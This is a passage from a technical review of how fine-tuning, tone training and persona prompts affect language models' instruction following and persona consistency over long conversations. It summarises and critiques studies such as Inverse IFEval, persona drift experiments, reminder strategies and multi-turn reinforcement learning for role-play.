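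The first term is the usual loss on the new facts. In the second, $r$ is a general instruction, $z$ is the original model's saved answer and $|z|$ is its length in tokens. The KL divergence compares the original model's next-token probabilities, $p_0$, with those of the model being trained, and the average runs over all the saved answers. This term is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Shi, Kou and Zhou set $\lambda$ to 0.25 and used equal numbers of new facts and saved answers in each update.

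The average decline over the five tests shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4. The models still learned the facts, as accuracy on the new questions rose by 15.5 points, compared with 15.2 under standard fine-tuning. IFEval replies kept 85% of their original length, and the model again wrote the letter in lowercase, at 195 words. LoRA was a poorer compromise because it cut the average decline only to 13.7 points and raised accuracy on the new questions by only 5.1.

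Several control runs changed one part of the remedy at a time.

| What training used to preserve old behaviour | IFEval change (points) | Average decline, five tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| KL term on the new factual answers | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| KL term on text the original model wrote without a prompt | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| General instructions with a public dataset's answers | −7.4 | 7.5 |
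| General instructions with the original model's answers, as ordinary SFT | −4.0 | 3.1 |
| General instructions with the original model's answers, with the KL term | −2.6 | 2.4 |

The last two rows differ only in the form of the loss, and their results are similar. The fourth and fifth rows use the same instructions and kind of loss but answers by different authors, and the average decline was more than twice as large with the dataset's answers. With those answers, the models' MATH-500 solutions kept their original length but accuracy still fell by 4.3 points, which is further evidence that changes in length don't explain the whole decline. The KL term on unprompted text covered exactly as many tokens as the full remedy, so its weaker result shows that the model needs training on answering requests. The comparison with the second row is less clean because the KL term covered only about a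 tenth as many tokens on the factual answers.

### What may carry over to tone

The experiment trained models with about four billion parameters on facts rather than tone. The mechanism should also apply to tone, because SFT uses the same loss whatever the examples contain. As this explanation predicts, the neutral-tone models that Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained also lost accuracy, even though their tone didn't change.

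Tone training probably does less damage than Shi, Kou and Zhou found. Their models learned from answers of about 30 tokens, whereas the warm replies in the *Nature* study were only 16% shorter than the originals, a change in the range where failures were rarest. Tone datasets also usually consist of ordinary conversations rewritten by another model, so they include many kinds of request. The closest control, which replayed a public dataset's answers, lost 7.4 points on IFEval, although its models were also learning facts. The role-play model Humanish scored 2.5 points lower on IFEval than the chat model it came from, which also suggests a loss far below 45 points.

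A small, carefully chosen set of in-character replies could weaken instruction following more than a broad one. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared training on full instruction datasets with training on selected subsets. The subsets often improved knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave the best IFEval score in all four settings.

The remedy is harder to apply to tone. New facts affect the answers to a narrow set of questions, so holding the model to its old answers elsewhere does little harm. But a tone affects every answer, so replaying the original model's answers would also pull the model back towards its original tone. A developer would have to find a way to keep the model following instructions without also keeping its old tone.

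### Habits that override instructions

Training can also make a behaviour so habitual that the model continues it when told not to. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with eight types of instruction that reverse conventions SFT data usually follow, such as tidy lists, commented code and correct answers. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and reviewers checked the results. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

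In one question, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using a list or separate paragraphs. In another, it must get only five of ten easy questions right. A third is a multiple-choice sum whose correct answer, 1,520, is not among the options, to test whether the model points this out. Model judges scored the replies and were right 98% of the time when checked against human experts.

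OpenAI's o3 had the best English score, 76%, and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had the worst, 30%. On unusual formatting alone, scores ranged from 16% to 73%. Models that did well on IFEval didn't always do well on this test: the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth here.

Models that reason before answering usually did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% in English, compared with 40% for the non-reasoning version. But on flawed English questions, the reasoning version scored 6%, compared with 35% for the non-reasoning version.

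Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute the failures to habits learned during SFT. That is plausible, but they did not test the same models before and after SFT. Some of their tasks are also hard in themselves. A model asked for one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third may fail because it miscounts.

Newer models have a similar weakness. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents on 60 multi-turn tasks. All 12 did worse on rules that oppose models' default behaviour than on the full set of rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points (5.8 on average). To find the default behaviour, they ran tasks without the rule in question on nine models, five of them among the 12. They could label only some rules this way and used existing annotations for others.

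The 5.8-point gap between the opposed rules and the full set understates the contrast, because the opposed rules make up 52% of the verdicts in the full set. The gap between the opposed rules and all the others is about $5.8/(1 - 0.52)$, or 12 points. Part of this gap exists because a model can satisfy a rule that matches its default even if it ignores the rule. Most verdicts came from a model judge, and a different judge agreed with it only 62% of the time. But the gap was also positive for all 12 models on the rules that programs checked. Huang and colleagues do not claim that any particular training caused the defaults.

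Tone training changes a model's defaults, so it changes which instructions conflict with them. In the following invented example, the rule is "Use no emotional language".

| Share of replies without emotional language | Rule absent | Rule present | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Warm model | 10% | 85% | 75 points |

The warm model breaks the rule more often, but the rule changes its behaviour five times as much as it changes the original model's. Testing each model with and without the rule would distinguish a change in default behaviour from a weaker response to instructions.

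### Less attention to the user's text

Older work found that instruction tuning can make a model worse at using information the user supplies. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. They tested eight open models and their official chat versions, which had been trained to follow instructions. Most chat versions made more errors than the models they came from.

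The errors were tied to the *chat template*, the role markers around each message. When Wang and colleagues removed the markers, the chat versions made far fewer errors. With the markers in place, a selected attention head in a middle layer gave less weight to the user's text and more to the assistant's.

To test whether attention was responsible, Wang and colleagues made two Llama 2 chat models attend more to the user's text. The larger model's recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, while removing the markers raised it to 95.8%. The extra attention recovered a little under half of the larger model's loss and about a third of the smaller model's. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the correction strength that worked best on this same test. On questions that also required arithmetic or counting, the correction slightly lowered both models' scores. The shift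 in attention probably explains only part of the loss.

Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn this bias from examples they can answer without reading the user's text closely. By their measure, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, the chat collection used in both warmth studies, depended strongly on the user's text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises supporting work by Goyal and colleagues. When a model already knows many of the answers in its training data, fine-tuning makes it rely more on what it knows and less on what the user supplies.

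As a remedy, Wang and colleagues marked the text-dependent training examples with a special token and then added the token to later requests. This improved recall in most cases, with mixed side effects. For Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT, recall rose from 34% to 70%, but GPT-4's rating of its general answers fell from 6.5 to 5.7.

*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) found that models with standard instruction tuning tended to attend most to the reply they were writing, while models trained on examples with relevant supplied text attended more to that text. If tone training on short, self-contained chats also makes models attend most to their own reply, it could make them imitate their earlier replies more, which contributes to instruction drift. However, the study measured attention only within a single reply.

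Training a model to rely on supplied text can weaken its instruction following. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, on tasks that require relying on supplied text. The model became more faithful to such text, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Its replies also became shorter, but the score fell considerably even among replies that stayed about as long as before.

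Retrieving a sentence is also different from obeying a rule, and a system prompt is not part of the user's text. Li and colleagues found that training can even increase attention to the system prompt. This route therefore more plausibly weakens adherence to the user's standing instructions than to the operator's, and the evidence for it is the weakest of the three.

### Is the ability lost or just unused?

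A low score after fine-tuning can mean that the model has lost an ability or that it still has the ability but does not use it. An unused ability should take much less retraining to restore than a lost one.

A developer can test a model's knowledge by scoring the same questions in two ways. Shi, Kou and Zhou compared the probabilities of MMLU's answer options, so a model could score well even if it no longer wrote usable answers. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) instead has the model write its answer in a chat, so a model that no longer gives a clean single letter scores lower. If the written score falls and the probability score does not, the model still has the knowledge. Shi, Kou and Zhou saw signs that written answers had become less usable on BIG-Bench Hard, where the share that the grading program could not read rose from 6% to 45%.

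Instruction following cannot be scored this way, because there is usually no fixed list of options and the test is whether the written reply obeys the instruction. The stable MMLU score therefore does not show that the ability to follow instructions survived. A better test is to retrain the model briefly on some old examples and see how much of its performance returns. In a controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. Retraining at that point restored accuracy to nearly 100%, and retraining after the new task was finished restored it to 96%, so the model had kept almost all of the old knowledge.

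The equivalent test for a tone-trained model would be to retrain it on a few kinds of checkable instruction and test it on others. A quick recovery would suggest the model still had the ability. The developer could give the same retraining to a base model that had never learned to follow instructions, to rule out that the tone-trained model had learned the ability again.

Repeated sampling takes fewer resources, but it is a weaker test. When Zhang, Lei and colleagues took the best of 32 answers to each question, four of five models scored close to 90% or higher. The models can therefore produce compliant answers, but not necessarily often. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 90% chance ($1 - 0.93^{32}$) of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts.

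Palit and colleagues tested whether a model still holds facts it has stopped recalling. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on new facts, then removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts without any retraining, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The old facts had mostly become inaccessible, although the model also suffered a slower, more permanent loss.

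When the new facts were arbitrary, the model also recovered many of the old ones without the edit as training continued, because the shared change stopped being useful. The shared change stayed useful when the new facts had a pattern, such as which carmaker makes each car model, and the old facts did not return without the edit. Tone is more like the second case, since it helps the model predict every training reply. If the comparison holds, longer tone training would not undo its own side effects. Removing the shared direction might restore instruction following but could also remove the tone, just as Palit and colleagues' edit lowered recall of the new facts.

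## How do a prompted persona and task instructions fare over a hundred turns?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models and found that a persona set by a system prompt fades noticeably over a hundred rounds of conversation, but the model still follows new instructions about as well as it did at the start. They also found that a model with a persona usually follows instructions slightly less well than the same model without one, and that this gap tends to narrow as the conversation gets longer.

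The studies in this section vary the conversation, the persona prompt or the reminders. Those that use a persona prompt show how it competes with a task. None of the studies varies the training, so they don't show what tone training does to a model. Even the study of coding sessions, which examines the manner developers have already trained into their assistants, doesn't compare models before and after that training.

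### Testing one conversation at ten lengths

Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave each model one of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat, or no character. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in character and not reveal that it was an AI. They tested two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron (4 to 49 billion parameters), as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

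Each model held two kinds of conversation, both 102 rounds long. In the interviews, the user asked about the character, for example "What is your favorite book or author?" In the task conversations, the user asked questions that real people had put to chatbots, such as a request for a shortbread recipe. Each conversation ran twice with the questions in a different order, for a total of 36 per model. All of them fit within the models' context windows, so the persona prompt stayed in the input throughout.

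To see how a model had changed by a given round, the researchers cut the conversation there and added a test question. They used ten cuts, at the rounds

$$k_i = \left\lfloor \frac{i \cdot t}{n-1} \right\rfloor, \quad i = 0, 1, \dots, n-1$$

With $t = 102$ rounds and $n = 10$ cuts, the model has seen 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 or 102 rounds before the question. Its score after $k$ rounds is

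$$\mathcal{M}(f_\theta, p, h_k, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} s\big(f_\theta(p, h_k, x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of test questions, $p$ is the persona prompt, $h_k$ is the first $k$ rounds and $s$ scores a single answer. To get HAL's IFBench score after 45 rounds, for example, the model receives HAL's system prompt, the first 45 rounds of HAL's conversation and one IFBench prompt. The researchers repeat this for all 294 prompts and average the results.

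The questions are the same at every conversation length, so a change in score can't come from harder questions. The answers also never enter the conversation, so one test can't influence the next. The weak point is that each model has only two conversations of each kind without a persona, and hundreds of test questions share them. One unusual conversation could shift the whole baseline for that model.

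### The persona fades soonest during tasks

A judge model rated every reply from 1 to 5 on the character's knowledge, the character's style and whether the model stayed in character. In the task conversations, all three ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. They fell by up to about two points, but this figure is approximate because Luz de Araujo and colleagues give most of their confidence intervals only as charts. In the interviews, the ratings were significantly lower only in the final rounds.

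The likely reason is that interview questions keep bringing up the character. "Where did you grow up?" calls for an answer from Lestat's life, while a request for a recipe doesn't. The difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens, so longer replies to the tasks don't explain it.

The persona also faded in two other tests. In the first, the model answered 44 questions from a personality interview. As the conversation got longer, its answers moved away from the character's known personality and towards those of the same model without a persona. In the second, the model answered questions about the character's life and expertise. In both kinds of conversation, a judge preferred its answers to the reference answers less often at every later point tested than at the start.

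The persona prompt is also a standing instruction. "Do not reveal that you are an AI" applies to every reply, and the rating for staying in character largely measures whether the model obeys it. The fall in that rating is therefore instruction drift as well as persona drift. The rating is also the study's only measure of whether the model follows an instruction given at the start, because the instruction tests all put their instructions in the latest message.

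### New instructions hold up better

| Test | Persona compared with no persona, at the start | Persona later, compared with its own start | Interviews compared with task conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Worse | Better at every length | Worse at first, better later |
| IFBench | Worse | No significant change at most lengths | Worse below 60 rounds, no significant difference after that |
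| Refusing harmful requests | Refuses less | Refuses more at every length | Refuses more in long conversations |
| Refusing harmless requests | Refuses more | Refuses more in interviews, less in task conversations | Refuses more |

The general instructions were 310 ordinary tasks, such as converting a decimal number to binary. A judge compared each answer with a reference answer and chose the better one. In the interviews, the models with personas improved until they matched the models without them. In the task conversations, both groups improved at first and then got worse, but the models with personas still finished better than they started.

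This is the least reliable of the four tests. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with the judge on 58%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. Often both answers were acceptable, so neither was clearly better. The judge was also told to prefer the more in-character answer when two were equally accurate. That rule should have lowered the scores as the personas faded, so it doesn't explain why the scores rose.

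IFBench is better evidence, because a program checks each answer. The persona models averaged about 24% and were generally a few points below the models without personas. Their changes from the start, with confidence intervals, all lie within about three percentage points of zero, and most are not significant. The steady decline that Luz de Araujo and colleagues describe in the task conversations is too small to establish for the persona models.

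The changes in refusals were much larger. The researchers used XSTest, a set of 450 requests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. At the start, a persona made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. Refusals of these requests then rose by up to roughly 40 points, reaching or passing the level of the models without personas. This result is reliable, since the judge and the human rater agreed on 98% of the refusals they both checked.

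The models also refused harmless requests more often in the interviews. Before the interview began, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but it refused the same request after 102 rounds.

### A trade-off or a return to default?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between keeping a persona and following instructions. The gap at the start gives this limited support. The models, questions and settings are the same with and without a persona, so the persona prompt must have lowered the scores. But the comparison models had no persona text, so some of the loss may come from having several extra instructions to obey, whatever they are about. A neutral system prompt of the same length would show how much of the loss is due to the character.

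The changes later in the conversation are weaker evidence for a trade-off, because the persona fades at the same time as the conversation gets longer. Suppose that a model without a persona scores $B(k)$ after $k$ rounds, that a fresh persona costs $C$ points, and that a fraction $\varphi(k)$ of the persona's influence remains. The persona model then scores

$$A(k) = B(k) - C\,\varphi(k)$$

In an invented example, a model without a persona scores 28% at the start of a conversation and 25% at the end. Adding a persona lowers the score by four points at the start but by only one point at the end, when a quarter of its influence remains. The model with the persona therefore scores 24% both times, even though it has become worse at following instructions, because the persona interferes less.

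Something similar may have happened on IFBench. In the long task conversations, the two groups converged because the models without a persona got worse, not because the persona models got better. On general instructions in the interviews, the persona models improved and caught up. A study that reported only the gap would not show which group had changed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that the narrowing reflects convergence to the baseline rather than better role-playing models.

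The wording of the replies also points to a return to default behaviour. The researchers used a program to find sets of words that distinguished persona replies from ordinary ones. For example, "Magnificent" marked Gemini's replies when it played Gaston, the boastful hunter, while "As an AI" marked its ordinary replies. As the conversations went on, the persona's typical words became rarer and the default ones more common. The return was only partial, with the program finding 41% fewer distinguishing sets of words in the last round than at the start (95% confidence interval, 36.5% to 45.7%).

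However, a return to default doesn't explain everything. In the interviews, the persona models refused harmless requests too often from the start and then refused even more, moving away from the default.

The trade-off between keeping a persona and following instructions isn't fixed either. Larger models lost less of the persona, and their instruction scores were closer to those of the same models without one, though the gaps remained significant even for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the persona and the task competed for a fixed capacity, models that kept the persona better should have followed instructions worse. A direct test would hold conversation length constant and vary how strongly the prompt asks for the persona.

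Most plausibly, a persona prompt modestly weakens instruction following from the first turn, and this effect shrinks as the prompt loses influence. Instruction following would then start lower than it does without a persona but decline no faster.

### Default manners shift too

A model without an assigned character still has a persona, the helpful and rather impersonal manner of an assistant. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this manner persists through long coding sessions, in which a model reads files, runs programs and edits code over hundreds or thousands of steps. Twenty-nine people donated 57 real sessions from the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps.

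Their method resembles the ten cuts. They copied the session at 12 points, told the model to set the coding aside and asked an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answer from 0 to 3. A model that says it has no preferences gets 3, and one that picks Python and explains why it loves it gets 0. The control replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the average difference over the set of questions $\mathcal{P}$:

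$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\left[\bar{J}_p^{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_p^{\text{session}}\right]$$

where $\bar{J}_p$ is the average score for question $p$. A positive gap means that the real session made the model sound less like its usual self.

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. There was almost no gap on factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

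The shift usually came early and then stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but a gap of 0.68 after 25. In the main tests, the models saw only about 30,000 characters of the session, which would limit any effect of the session growing longer. But the pattern was the same when Ding and colleagues gave a model the full text. *Compaction*, in which the software replaces older history with a summary, also made little difference, changing the gap by an average of −0.03 over 169 compactions.

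Sessions about unrelated work shifted the models' manner about as much as the real session did. This suggests that the kind of text matters more than the particular history, and that a model's default behaviour depends on the text it has just processed, rather than being a fixed point to which every persona returns.

The size of the shift is uncertain. The main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 across all 57 sessions, but four other judges gave lower figures, one of them −0.116. Combining the two judges with the most extreme results gave a gap of 0.025, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Differences between models are more robust. In tests from September 2026, the main judge gave Claude Opus 5 a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 a gap of 0.01.

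### Did the work suffer as well?

Ding and colleagues found no general decline in coding. They stopped the main session at 25 points and asked three models for the next tool call, meaning the next command to run or file to open. The models matched the original agent's choices better after the real session than after an equally long session about another task. Most of this benefit probably came from seeing the right file names and error messages, and the benefit was close to zero where the recent text concerned a different task. When replies without a usable tool call counted as failures, the benefit was significant for only one of the three models. On four fresh tasks, with three attempts each, the session had no consistent effect.

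Format instructions fared worse. At several points in a session, the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting marks. The four Claude models in the table followed this instruction less often after real session text than after filler. The table's compliance figures combine three sessions, and its other columns come from the main session.

| Model | Persona gap (scale of 0 to 3) | Loss in format compliance (points) | Median reply length compared with filler |
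|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 52.9 | 2.3 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 20.3 | 6.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 37.9 | 7.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 17.5 | 7.9 times |

Opus 4.1 is evidence against persona drift as the cause of the format failures. Its manner didn't drift at all, yet it broke the format more often and its replies lengthened the most. A simpler explanation is that the models were imitating the session, which another Claude model had produced. Most models from other companies kept to the format, though several also wrote much longer replies.

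The wording of the instruction also mattered. The session had no effect when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give an exact output, such as one word or a fixed piece of data.

Experiments with reminders also suggest that persona and format can fail separately. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange after the session. When the exchange only reminded the model that it was an AI without preferences, its usual manner returned, but it followed the format only about 30% of the time. When the exchange only demonstrated the format, compliance rose to about 95%, but the manner didn't change. Combining the two restored both the manner and the format. The persona result is a little circular, because the researchers told the model that it had no preferences and then tested it by asking for them.

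In a later test of four other formats with Claude Sonnet 5, compliance was 82.1% without a reminder and 90.2% with the combined reminder. A similar exchange about unit conversions, which didn't mention the persona, raised compliance to 89.4%, so restoring the persona added almost nothing.

### How much do reminders slow the fading?

Reminders can slow persona drift considerably, but none of them stopped it in the largest comparison. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, split evenly between a model playing a student with ADHD and a model playing a friend who asks about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student, with either strong or moderate symptoms.

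After every four turns, all four models rated those turns on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the seventh, by which point the student had almost stopped showing the symptoms the prompt described.

The researchers compared three kinds of reminder. The first was two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, and the second repeated the whole persona prompt. They adapted both from the equilibrium study by Dongre and colleagues. For the third, another model compared the latest ratings with those from the first check and wrote a short instruction about the behaviours that had changed, such as an instruction to show more restlessness. Each reminder stayed in the input for only one reply. Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth checks, and others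 came only when the score had moved far enough from its first value.

| Reminder | Timing | Change in score per check, after the second check | Reduction in rate of decline | Median change, first to last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −2.39 | | −21.0 |
| Two sentences | Fixed | −1.86 | 22% | −15.5 |
| Two sentences | When drift appears | −1.74 | 27% | −15.2 |
| Whole persona prompt | Fixed | −1.56 | 35% | −13.2 |
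| Whole persona prompt | When drift appears | −1.47 | 38% | −12.9 |
| Instruction about the changed behaviours | When drift appears | −0.32 | 87% | −6.9 |

The reduction compares the rate of decline with a reminder, $b_r$, with the rate without one, $b_0$:

$$1 - \frac{b_r}{b_0}$$

For the last row this is $1 - 0.32/2.39$, or 87%. That figure covers only the period after the second check, when reminders could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the median loss was about two thirds smaller with this reminder than with no reminder.

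Waiting for drift to appear gave no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. Repeating the whole prompt worked somewhat better than the two sentences, but the difference was not significant when Leins and colleagues analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately.

The 87% figure probably overstates how well the third reminder preserves the persona. The reminder's requests and the judges' scores were based on the same 18 questionnaire items, so the model may have learned from each reminder which behaviours to display for the next rating. The target was also the model's behaviour at the first check rather than the persona as written, so the reminder would preserve a poor initial portrayal. Because this reminder combined several features and came only when drift appeared, the experiment can't show which feature helped.

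Some of the decline may not be drift. The judges saw only four turns at a time, and a student who has already described losing homework has little reason to mention it again. A human who read the whole conversation might rate the character as more consistent than the judges did, but the study included no human ratings.

Leins and colleagues also gave the student no task beyond the conversation, so their results don't show whether a model that is regularly reminded of its persona becomes worse at following its other instructions. The gap that Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured at the start of their conversations suggests that it might, since a reminder that restored the persona would also restore its harm to instruction following.

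## Is a persona trained into the weights steadier than a prompted one?

Training can make a persona steadier over long conversations, but fine-tuning on example dialogues alone often doesn't. The methods that work best reward or correct the model's own replies in long conversations it holds during training. On some large models, a two-sentence system prompt produces a persona at least as strong as fine-tuning does.

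The studies in this section vary the training, and several also vary conversation length, so they come closest to showing how persona training affects long conversations. But over many turns, they mostly measure whether the persona itself holds. None of them gives a persona-tuned model an unrelated standing instruction, such as a word limit, and checks at each turn whether the model still follows it.

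### Rewarding a model for staying in character

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to stay in character as a therapy patient, a student and a chat partner. Simulated patients otherwise tend to recover after a few kind words, and simulated students let the teacher talk them into a different learning style. The character description stayed in the prompt after training, so the model learned to maintain a prompted persona rather than adopt a particular one by default.

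A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored consistency in three ways. *Prompt-to-line* consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona prompt $P$:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge finds reply $r_t$ consistent and 0 otherwise. *Line-to-line* consistency compares each reply with all the earlier ones, and one contradiction is enough to fail it:

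$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

*Q&A* consistency asks questions about the character and compares the answers implied by the conversation so far with those in the prompt.

Line-to-line consistency is a poor measure of drift, because a model that has drifted from its persona can still produce lines that are consistent with each other. In the original Llama and Mistral models, line-to-line consistency rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line consistency fell. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, then with reinforcement learning that used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency, in percent, for conversations of four lengths.

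| Role and training | 10 turns | 20 turns | 40 turns | 60 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, original model | 73.8 | 68.0 | 63.8 | 57.1 |
| Patient, SFT | 67.3 | 57.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Patient, reinforcement learning | 95.3 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Student, original model | 84.8 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| Student, SFT | 76.0 | 82.5 | 90.3 | 81.7 |
| Student, reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
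| Chat partner, original model | 48.8 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 71.4 |
| Chat partner, SFT | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| Chat partner, reinforcement learning | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.3 |

Only the patient role shows whether training slows a decline, because the original model hardly declined as a student and improved as a chat partner. As a patient, the original model lost 16.7 points between 10 and 60 turns, while the model trained with reinforcement learning lost 7.6. The model trained only with SFT started lower and lost 15.0 points.

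Each score averages the whole conversation, which hides some of the late decline. If conversations of different lengths follow the same course, the original patient's average over turns 41 to 60 is

$$\frac{60 \times 57.1 - 40 \times 63.8}{20} \approx 44\%$$

and the trained patient's is about 86%. These estimates are very rough, since there were apparently only ten test conversations at each length.

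According to the abstract, training cut inconsistency by over 55%. That figure seems to be the chat partner's relative gain in consistency, which rose 58.5%, from 61.9% to 98.1%. The student's consistency rose by 20.6% and the patient's by 37.6%, also in relative terms. Inconsistency, the share of replies that don't fit the persona, fell by much more: 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient.

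The same judge supplied the rewards and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Human raters agreed with the judge's prompt-to-line verdicts 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the role. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that human ratings of the trained models' conversations support the improvement.

### Did the training weaken instruction following?

Abdulhai and colleagues checked for side effects with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares single answers with those of a reference model. The original model won 22.92% of comparisons, and the trained model won 21.84%, or 22.49% after correcting for answer length. They conclude that the training does not harm general instruction following.

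The difference is too small to suggest a serious loss, but the comparison is inexact. The length correction changes the win rate of every model in the table except the original Llama models, including the one compared here, so one column may repeat the other for those models. The training details also list Llama 3 8B rather than Llama 3.1 8B, and the results don't show which of the three role-trained models was tested.

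AlpacaEval also scores overall answer quality instead of checking each constraint with a program. At most, the result is evidence against a large loss of instruction following at the start of a conversation.

### Why imitation is not enough

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put more of the character into the weights. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on characters from books, using one version of the model as a teacher and another as a student. The teacher's prompt contained a full character profile of about 2,000 tokens, while the student's, in the final stage of training, contained a summary of about 100. The student held conversations of up to 40 turns, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. In the tests, all the models received only the short summary.

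Between 10 and 60 turns, this model's prompt-to-line consistency fell from 88.2 to 83.0. With a version of Abdulhai and colleagues' reinforcement learning, it fell from 86.0 to 74.0, and with SFT from 82.0 to 60.0. The drop with SFT was more than four times the drop with the new method. A test of short conversations would have missed most of this difference, because the models were within about six points of each other at turn 10.

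The likely reason is that SFT only trains the model to continue conversations that stay in character. In use, the model has to continue from its own replies, so a reply that breaks character becomes an example for later ones. Training on the model's own long conversations gives it practice at recovering from these lapses. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's own conversations with ready-made ones, its role-play scores fell more than when they removed any other part of the method.

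Even the best version benefited from a longer prompt. With only the summary, it scored 86% as high as it did with the full profile, compared with 78% for reinforcement learning and 71% for SFT. The 60-turn comparison didn't include an untrained model given the full profile, so it shows which training method is steadiest but not whether training beats a detailed prompt. All three main benchmarks test role-play, so they can't show whether the model followed other instructions.

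SFT can also reduce a model's abilities without improving consistency. According to the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), SFT on role-play data left consistency in general role-play about the same but significantly reduced the models' general abilities as agents. Lai and colleagues found only small losses after role-play training, but they tested knowledge and reasoning, not agent tasks.

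### Fine-tuned speakers in simulated meetings

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, compared trained and prompted personas in simulated meetings where the speakers also had an agenda to follow. They fine-tuned three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council meetings. The models then played the real participants, and each meeting ended when a simulated clock ran out rather than after a fixed number of turns. The comparison models had the same persona prompts but no fine-tuning.

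Merrill and Srivastava used a classifier to guess which participant had spoken each line, and measured drift as the change in its accuracy from the first tenth of a meeting to the last. Average drift, regardless of direction, was 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning. Drift was smaller after fine-tuning in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered the three models, three kinds of meeting, and transcripts with and without labels for actions such as proposing a motion.

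This is weak evidence of a general improvement. If fine-tuning made no difference, there would still be about a 12% chance of at least 12 of the 18 comparisons favouring it. The overall improvement comes entirely from four comparisons, for GPT-OSS and Qwen in the court hearings, where average drift fell from 0.37 to 0.11. In the other 14, it rose slightly, from about 0.06 to 0.07.

Some of the fine-tuned models' drift was also towards the persona, as the classifier recognised the speakers more easily late in the meeting. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that a model has little to continue at the start of a meeting, while later turns look more like its training examples. An average that ignores direction counts this improvement as drift.

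The models received at most 1,024 tokens of the conversation at a time. The late turns therefore test whether a character persists through a long series of generated replies, but not whether a growing history weakens the system prompt's effect.

Results on the meeting itself were mixed. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning, without the action labels.

| Model | Agenda items covered | Votes attempted when due | Questions properly answered |
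|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63 → 94 | 17 → 55 | 52 → 68 |
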